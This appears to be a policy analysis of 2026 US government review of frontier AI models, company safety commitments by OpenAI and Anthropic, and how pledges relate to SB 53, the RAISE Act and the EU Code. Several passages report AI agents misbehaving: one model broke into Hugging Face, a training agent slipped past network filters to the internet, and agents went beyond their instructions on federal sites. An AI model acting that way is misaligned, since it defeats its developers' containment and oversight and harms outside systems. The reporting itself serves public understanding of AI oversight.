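The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. It argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a similar complaint, describing officials' choice of customers as "No law. No process. No oversight." A week before the GPT-5.6 preview, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) had already described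 a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

The criticism is most convincing on early access. By mid-July, the government was approving the lists of partners who could use certain models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a CNBC report, which Constantin (2026) describes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

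The evidence for a general licensing system is weaker. Under a normal licensing system, it is illegal for any developer in a defined category to launch without permission. The interventions in June involved two companies and models with exceptional hacking abilities. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, though it had good reason to expect that refusing would hurt it more than waiting two weeks. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls this a system of "soft compliance", in which companies have no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao [高], 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, includes her view.

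### Was the threat justified, and did it help?

Many security experts thought the government had no good reason to restrict Anthropic's models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

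Anthropic's own tests found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Stamos's review supports it. The government hasn't published its evidence, so it may have had other reasons for concern. Stamos's argument was about the controls on Anthropic, so it doesn't show that testing GPT-5.6 before a wide launch was a mistake.

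The controls led Anthropic to change its safeguards. Its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If an attacker can get the same help from a weaker model, the classifier adds little security and mostly hinders legitimate users.

Outsiders know even less about GPT-5.6. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government, but he didn't describe them. The government's request clearly changed the launch, but without those details outsiders can't tell whether it made the model safer.

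When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside the testers, and quickly report serious jailbreaks. These promises may be the more lasting result, and they built on testing Anthropic had already done for almost two years. But they came immediately after a severe sanction, and Short and Toffel linked explicit threats to weaker follow-through.

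### A framework the public can't read

An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, went to the White House to review it. Gao reports that only the companies at the meeting received the details and that some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle those details. Five Democratic senators had written to the White House beforehand to ask how it would evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's models.

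Gao reports that officials told the companies the review would not cover open-weight models for now. This gap is significant because anyone can download and modify these models, and a developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. If an open-weight model became as good at hacking as Mythos 5, testing before release would matter more for that model than for one a company could switch off.

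Secrecy may also help the largest companies. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In their letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations warned that a framework shared only with big developers could entrench them. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but asked it to publish the standards and procedures. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group on the right.

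The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the White House doesn't appear to have released it since. Without it, outsiders can't tell which models are covered or what the government expects a developer to do after a worrying test result.

This also makes it hard to judge how the review affected later launches, including those of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 4. Altman predicted in July that OpenAI's next model would have a "much smoother" passage, but an uneventful launch could mean that the developer had finished its government tests early, that the tests found nothing serious, or that the model never went through the review. Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by recording in each system card when the government tested the model and how the launch changed as a result,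 if at all.

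## What happens when keeping a promise is expensive

A company that already publishes a system card with every model gives up nothing by promising to keep doing so. A promise is tested only when keeping it would slow the company down, cost it money or help a rival. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have several times had to decide whether to keep promises in their own policies under those conditions. By most accounts OpenAI fell far short of one promise, and both companies loosened others. But both have also held back a model or stopped training when no law required them to.

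### A game with two companies

Suppose two AI companies have each promised to finish a long set of safety tests before they release a model. The table shows invented payoffs, with company A's first.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks its promise** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B keeps its promise, company A gets 3 points by keeping its own and 4 by breaking it, because breaking it lets A reach customers first. If B breaks its promise, A gets 1 point by keeping its own and 2 by breaking it. A gets one more point by breaking its promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore break their promises and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

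Suppose a company loses *c* points for breaking a promise. A company that breaks its promise alone then gets 4 − *c*, and if both break theirs, each gets 2 − *c*. Keeping its promise is better for A when 3 > 4 − *c* if B keeps its promise, and when 1 > 2 − *c* if B breaks it. Both conditions hold if *c* is greater than 1.

The loss from breaking a promise must be larger if the company might not be caught. If outsiders discover only one broken promise in five, the penalty on discovery must exceed 5 points to make the expected loss exceed 1. For this reason, a company risks little by breaking a vague promise. A more valuable model can also increase the gain from breaking a promise. If it raises the lone breaker's payoff from 4 to 6, a loss of 2 is no longer enough to make the company keep its promise, even if the company is as honest as before.

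The penalty for breaking a promise also has to apply to both companies. If A loses 1.5 points for breaking its promise and B loses nothing, A keeps its promise, B breaks its own, and A ends up with 1, the worst payoff in the table. A could avoid this by promising to keep its word only if B does. If B believes this, it will prefer restraint, because it gets 3 points for joint restraint and 2 for a race. This works only if A can see whether B is complying and respond.

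### Where the cost can come from

Without a law, only people whose support a company needs can penalise it for breaking a promise. Customers may leave if they think a product is unsafe, although many would rather have a better model sooner and can't judge its risks. A good reputation matters most to a company that has presented itself as more careful than its rivals. Government favour can also matter a great deal, as OpenAI's acceptance of a restricted launch in June 2026 suggests.

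Staff have more power than most customers because experienced AI researchers are hard to replace and know what happens inside the company. But they can't put much pressure on the company if they have to keep quiet. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Sam Altman said the company had never enforced this provision and would change its paperwork. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

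Investors can push in either direction. Some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, while another thought the warnings were credible, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Rost expects competition to weaken promises over time, because a company that spends less on safety can undercut one that spends more.

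### The computing power OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to spend four years on the problem, using 20% of the computing power it had already secured. OpenAI also needed computing power for its products.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people ten months later, after both its leaders had resigned. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, so it gave no reason for the shortfall.

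The wording makes a breach hard to prove. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and so owed 20. It could have kept the promise by providing five units a year for four years, or one unit a year for three years and 17 in the last. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team which schedule applied. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem, not just to this team, so it might have counted work by other teams.

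The promise was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. If OpenAI's supply grew fivefold, the promised 20% would be 4% of the new total. According to Kahn's sources, the team didn't get the promised compute.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI loosened a different promise in April 2025, when it revised its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, a model with "High" dangerous capabilities needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. In the revision, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

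OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. To weaken those safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

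Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The conditions prevent OpenAI from copying a careless competitor, but they let the competitor set the minimum. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 80 and the rival at 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent such a large drop, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

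### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, includes stronger protections against misuse and theft. The table shows promises Anthropic has relaxed since 2024 and the reasons it gave.

| Date | Earlier promise | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Comprehensive tests at least every three months | At least every six months | Frequent testing left too little time for better testing |
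| March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one | Dropped | Dangerous capabilities don't fall neatly into levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | The main danger was many people using a jailbroken model, not a theft by one of a few employees |
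| February 2026 | "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations | One company can't control the overall risk, and pausing alone could make it worse |

Anthropic's explanation for the May 2025 change is plausible, but the company narrowed the security standard the same month it first applied it. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had reconsidered the threat or would have struggled to meet the original standard. As Rost points out, no outside body could require the company to justify the decision.

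The February 2026 revision was much more significant. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In the new version, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies did not.

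Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that making such commitments alone didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

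Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave two further reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking governments and other companies to act. Second, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide alone. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

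Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, for as long as the lead lasts. The second is when all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic can't yet match them. In the game, this amounts to keeping the promise if the rival does, which protects Anthropic from getting only 1 point. But because there are more than two AI companies, a single careless or secretive rival could release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

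### When Anthropic held back

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They include classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it has added the safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also says its policy pushed it to develop better filters. Anthropic kept its promise in this case, but it later wrote that it had met the standard "at reasonable costs", so the episode doesn't show what it would do if compliance meant losing its place in the market.

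Limiting Mythos Preview was probably more expensive. In April 2026, after seeing how many software flaws the model could find, Anthropic offered it only to selected partners and gave up general sales of its most capable model, at least for a time. The decision also had some commercial benefits, because the partners could still use the model and news that a model is too dangerous to release advertises how capable it is.

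Anthropic doesn't appear to have been keeping a specific written promise. The February 2026 policy set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but no separate one for hacking. Anthropic had also dropped its general promise to pause, at most about two months earlier. In an April update to the policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. Mythos Preview shows that a company can use that freedom, but it can also choose not to.

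### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. In response, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running research tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its tests and slowed Astra's release.

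Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

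The second pause also followed a containment failure. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot, though it was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing other incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its added safeguards.

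OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The lost time probably mattered more than the money, because OpenAI competes on how quickly it can improve its models.

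Days before OpenAI disclosed its first pause, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore accepted a delay without knowing that its rivals would do the same, which is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a loss for the sake of caution.

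The pause is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a long delay. The first pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products during it. Another break-in could also have damaged OpenAI's reputation and exposed it to legal claims. Pausing may have been the profitable choice if continuing was likely to cause an expensive accident.

OpenAI was also keeping a written promise, because its framework required safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level. Altman gave a similar explanation in August, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. But the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI another reason to act at the same time, so we can't tell whether the framework alone would have been enough.

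By December OpenAI was making much the same argument about competition that Anthropic had made in February. It said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and called for shared limits, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

### What part governments played

No public evidence shows that a government instrument triggered any of these decisions.

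| Decision | Possible government role | More direct cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shortfall on compute, 2023–24 | None known; the White House commitments asked for safety research but set no amount | Leadership's choices about scarce chips |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals, 2025 | None known; the Seoul text allows changes if companies explain them | Concern about less careful developers |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, 2025 | US and UK institutes tested the classifiers | The company's own policy |
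| Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, 2026 | Anthropic cited the lack of federal action | Competition and uncertain test results |
| Limited release of Mythos Preview, 2026 | None known; it came before the June order and export controls | The company's own tests |
| OpenAI's first pause, disclosed in August 2026 | Pressure from lawmakers | The Hugging Face attack and the company's framework |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Pressure from lawmakers; incidents on federal websites | An agent's escape onto the internet |

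Governments may still have influenced the 2026 pauses indirectly. Lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI had also seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic's models offline in June, so it had reason to worry about what officials might do after another serious incident. However, Condon reported that President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", which is some evidence against such influence.

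Anthropic's revision shows that a government-backed promise may matter little once a company finds it too restrictive. In Seoul, Anthropic promised to hold back any model whose risks stayed above its thresholds. Its new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, because the policy makes some delays depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons in detail. But if that is enough to excuse the change, the Seoul promise could hardly have held Anthropic to a costly pause.

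### Learning from experience or retreating under pressure

Supporters of Anthropic's revision say people should judge a new policy by whether it is better, without presuming that any change is a betrayal. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post defending the change, warns that companies will otherwise be afraid to admit mistakes. Its writer would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if they had expected it to be so hard to change. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger TheZvi, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, argued for the revision and now prefers ambitious goals to specific commitments.

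Critics reply that Anthropic made a firm promise and later added a condition. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying they might revise the policy as they learned more, but never saying it depended on other companies adopting similar policies. The commenter argues that Anthropic could have written this condition into the policy if it had been there all along.

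A member of Anthropic's board defended the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A promise to pause is similarly useful because it is meant for the moment when a company most wants to continue, so finding that a pause would be expensive is a poor reason to drop it. A much better reason would be finding that a pause would make the world less safe, but a company under pressure has a strong incentive to believe this.

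The timing of a revision can help to show whether a company changed a promise because it had learned something or because it no longer wanted to keep it. A change made well before the promise becomes hard to keep is less suspicious than one made just as the company needs it. Anthropic said it was acting before it reached the higher capability levels, and that the situation it feared, in which careful companies paused while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. However, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but the old promise may have been close to becoming hard to keep.

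Anthropic learned that its tests often gave unclear results, but that doesn't by itself justify dropping a promise to pause. The company could have treated unclear results as a reason for caution, as it had with its ASL-3 safeguards. The argument about competitive pressure explains the change much better than the test results do.

A company that is learning should also tighten its rules sometimes. Anthropic did so in the same revision, which requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months and to have outsiders review the reports in certain circumstances. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults on changes to the policy, the power to approve those reviewers. These additions make Anthropic easier to check, but they don't replace a promise to stop.

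OpenAI's response to the summer's incidents looks more like learning, because the company strengthened its controls after they failed. It now monitors more of its training, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI was late by its own standard. In 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra had reached that level, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

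Companies could make these judgements easier by announcing proposed changes several months ahead and saying what evidence would lead them to restore a promise. Anthropic commits only to publishing a new version by the day it takes effect, which gives outsiders no guaranteed time to object.

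## How voluntary promises become law, or delay it

OpenAI and Anthropic could loosen their safety policies because they had written them themselves, but a law is harder for a company to change. Defenders of pledges expect lawmakers to adopt the pledges' terms eventually, while sceptics expect lawmakers to see a signed pledge as a reason not to legislate. Both could be right, since the same promise might supply the wording for a California law and help to prevent a federal one.

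### From pledge to legal text

The first claim is easier to check, because anyone can compare a law with earlier pledges. The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 that September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

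The table shows how three practices appear across these texts. The entries for the Code come from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the official wording. The entries for California come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Practice | Voluntary version | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Seoul, 2024: publish one, with thresholds | Give the EU's AI Office a full copy, with measurable risk tiers | Publish one and comply with it | Publish a safety protocol |
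| Incident reports | White House, 2023: share information about dangerous capabilities, with no deadline | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Model reports | White House, 2023: publish reports on new models | Full report to the AI Office by launch; public summary only where necessary | Public report by launch | None in the bill as first passed; the final deal followed California's approach |

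The pledges' influence on the law is clearest for safety frameworks. In SB 53, California's legislators noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but found that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The companies had shown that they could write frameworks, and the gaps in their reporting became an argument for a law.

SB 53 requires a framework to cover much of what companies promised in Seoul, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the role of outside assessors. Legislators also used the threshold from Biden's executive order, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, to define which models the law covers. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework.

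Legislators left out the most demanding Seoul promise, that companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high. The bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis. In a California Legislature analysis, late amendments are shown cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

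New York's legislature first passed a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final deal moved the law towards California's focus on disclosure. The EU Code does contain a version of the Seoul promise. Its signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, and otherwise to withhold, restrict or withdraw it as necessary.

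SB 53 legally requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. They can still change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It appears to allow revisions like the one Anthropic made in February 2026. It also gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises, since breaking one is now illegal.

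The law enforces the commitments that companies write for themselves, so ambiguous wording can give a company a defence. In an early accusation under the law, in February 2026, The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with High hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had complied because the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, though it admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

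The rules on incident reporting draw less on the pledges, because the companies never said what counted as an incident or how quickly they would report one. These rules now differ a good deal. An OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to fit the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days of learning that their model was involved. California's definition is much narrower, and even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. OpenAI might not have had to report the attack in California unless the model had also deceived the company to get around its controls.

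SB 53 requires model reports that developers were already in the habit of publishing. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and a system card counts if it contains the required information. Deploying a model means making it available to any third party for a purpose other than mainly developing or evaluating it, so a company can't avoid the requirement by calling a public release "experimental". If the law had been in force in March 2025, Google's 22-day delay in publishing a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have broken it, provided that the model was above the computing threshold. OpenAI couldn't have excused the missing report for GPT-4.1 by pointing to its better models.

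SB 53 also covers some of what happens before launch. Large developers must give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries because the law exempts them from California's public records act.

### Signing the EU Code

The Code is voluntary in a narrower sense than the White House and Seoul commitments. The AI Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for providers of the most advanced models. Companies can choose only how to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code and follow it get more legal certainty and less paperwork. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies must demonstrate compliance by other means if they don't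 sign.

The Commission lists 21 full signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as it had announced (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*), so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the list.

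Meta had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which had no legal consequences, but refused to sign the Code, which regulators would use to judge its conduct. Sceptics of pledges would expect this. However, the Code is also far more detailed, so Meta may have objected to its content more than to its enforcement. Meta still has to comply with the Act.

The Code's drafters added requirements to what companies already did. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". For example, signatories must allow a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must normally give independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. Typical company frameworks scored poorly in the study by Stelling and colleagues, so a signatory could not meet the Code just by submitting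 one.

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025. The Commission had to wait another year before it could demand information, get access to models or order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For that first year, the Act resembled a pledge in that a company that ignored it faced no immediate penalty from the Commission.

The Commission can now also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also needs enough staff to use these powers well, and the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted its AI safety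 unit to grow to 100 people.

### What companies did when the law arrived

Most of the largest developers had frameworks before either the EU's duties or California's SB 53 took effect, so their frameworks don't show that laws achieve what pledges can't. Stronger evidence would be companies that published a framework or a model report only once the law required it. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, but only as an addition to its existing policy.

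xAI fits the pattern better. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it had no system card for the model and only a draft framework. On 31 July it said it would sign the Code's safety chapter, two days before the EU's duties began. The final framework and the card both date from August.

The timing suggests that the EU had some influence, but not that the law forced xAI to publish either document. xAI had launched Grok 4 before the duties began, so it had until 2027 to bring the model into compliance. The Code also requires signatories to give their full reports to the AI Office, not to the public. xAI also faced pressure from critics and had its Seoul promise to keep.

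xAI also reportedly launched Grok 4.5 without a card in July 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for six months. If the model was above the threshold and xAI had not published the same information elsewhere, the launch broke California's law. A month later, ten days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, xAI dated a card for Grok 4.6. That could be a response to the new powers, but xAI had also published cards before the Commission had them.

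Mistral may be complying with the law while breaking its promise in Seoul to publish a framework. It signed the Code, but the Future of Life Institute still listed it in June 2026 as having no published framework. Mistral may have given one to the AI Office privately, since signatories have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a serious risk.

### How a pledge can prevent a law

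In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explain how companies use voluntary action to head off regulation. In their model, companies first decide how much to improve voluntarily. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. Companies can prevent the campaign by improving just enough that a law would no longer be worth the effort.

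Suppose a law would be worth 10 points to the public and cost companies 8, and a successful campaign for it would cost the public 4. Without voluntary action, the public gains 6 points by campaigning, so it campaigns. Now suppose companies voluntarily adopt measures worth 7 points to the public, at a cost to themselves of 5. A law would add only 3 points, less than the 4 a campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. Companies save 3 points, and the public gets 7 points instead of 6.

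Preventing a law can therefore benefit everyone under conditions that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identify. They also used the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut toxic releases more where these groups had more members.

The good result depends on the public knowing what the voluntary measures are worth. If they seem to be worth 7 points but are worth only 2, the public gives up a gain of 6 points for a gain of 2. This is a serious problem for AI pledges, because outsiders can check so few of them. Companies could also abandon their measures after the campaign disbands, and the public would have to organise again.

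A pledge can have displaced a law in this way only if the law had a real chance of passing and the pledge made people less willing to push for it.

### The 2026 bills in Congress

Much of the debate in Congress has been about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The main federal proposals of 2026 were as follows.

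| Proposal | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, a House draft (June) | Require transparency and outside audits; override state laws on AI development for three years | Part of it became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Require model cards, frameworks, audits and incident reports under one national standard | Introduced in the House |
| Draft from bipartisan Senate talks (September) | Create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws | Talks stalled |
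| AI Emergency Button Act (September) | Create an AI "kill switch" | Blocked in the Senate |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill (September) | Set enforceable standards; require 45 days' access before release | Blocked in the Senate |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the June draft bill. *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules* (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026) describes it as a ban on state regulation of AI development. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

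The US House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) uses definitions that closely match California's. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, just as SB 53 does. A promise first made voluntarily could therefore move from California's law into a federal law that overrides the state's.

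The federal version wouldn't necessarily be weaker. Under the draft, the theft of model weights would count as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Licensed auditors would also assess whether a developer's framework is adequate, whereas California had dropped its audit requirement. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggests that similar laws in California and New York could be harder for the federal government to override.

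*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Obernolte later put the parts about frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The draft from the Senate talks went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government stop releases, which no US pledge or state law had done.

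On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The bill would have required developers to give a new AI Safety Board access to models at least 45 days before release. The June executive order had asked for voluntary access up to 30 days before release. The bill would also have required developers to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

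### Would Congress have acted without the pledges?

Trump and six AI companies signed their accord on the same day that Cruz blocked Warner's bill. The pledge appears to have displaced a law, and some politicians' remarks support that reading. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" instead of describing the legislation he wanted. When reporters asked Trump why tech leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

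Cruz gave different reasons, saying that Warner's bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, presented AI as a race with China, and warned against legislating hastily. Roll Call does not report him saying that the accord made a law unnecessary. He could have had other motives, but he had been making the same arguments about China and state laws for two years.

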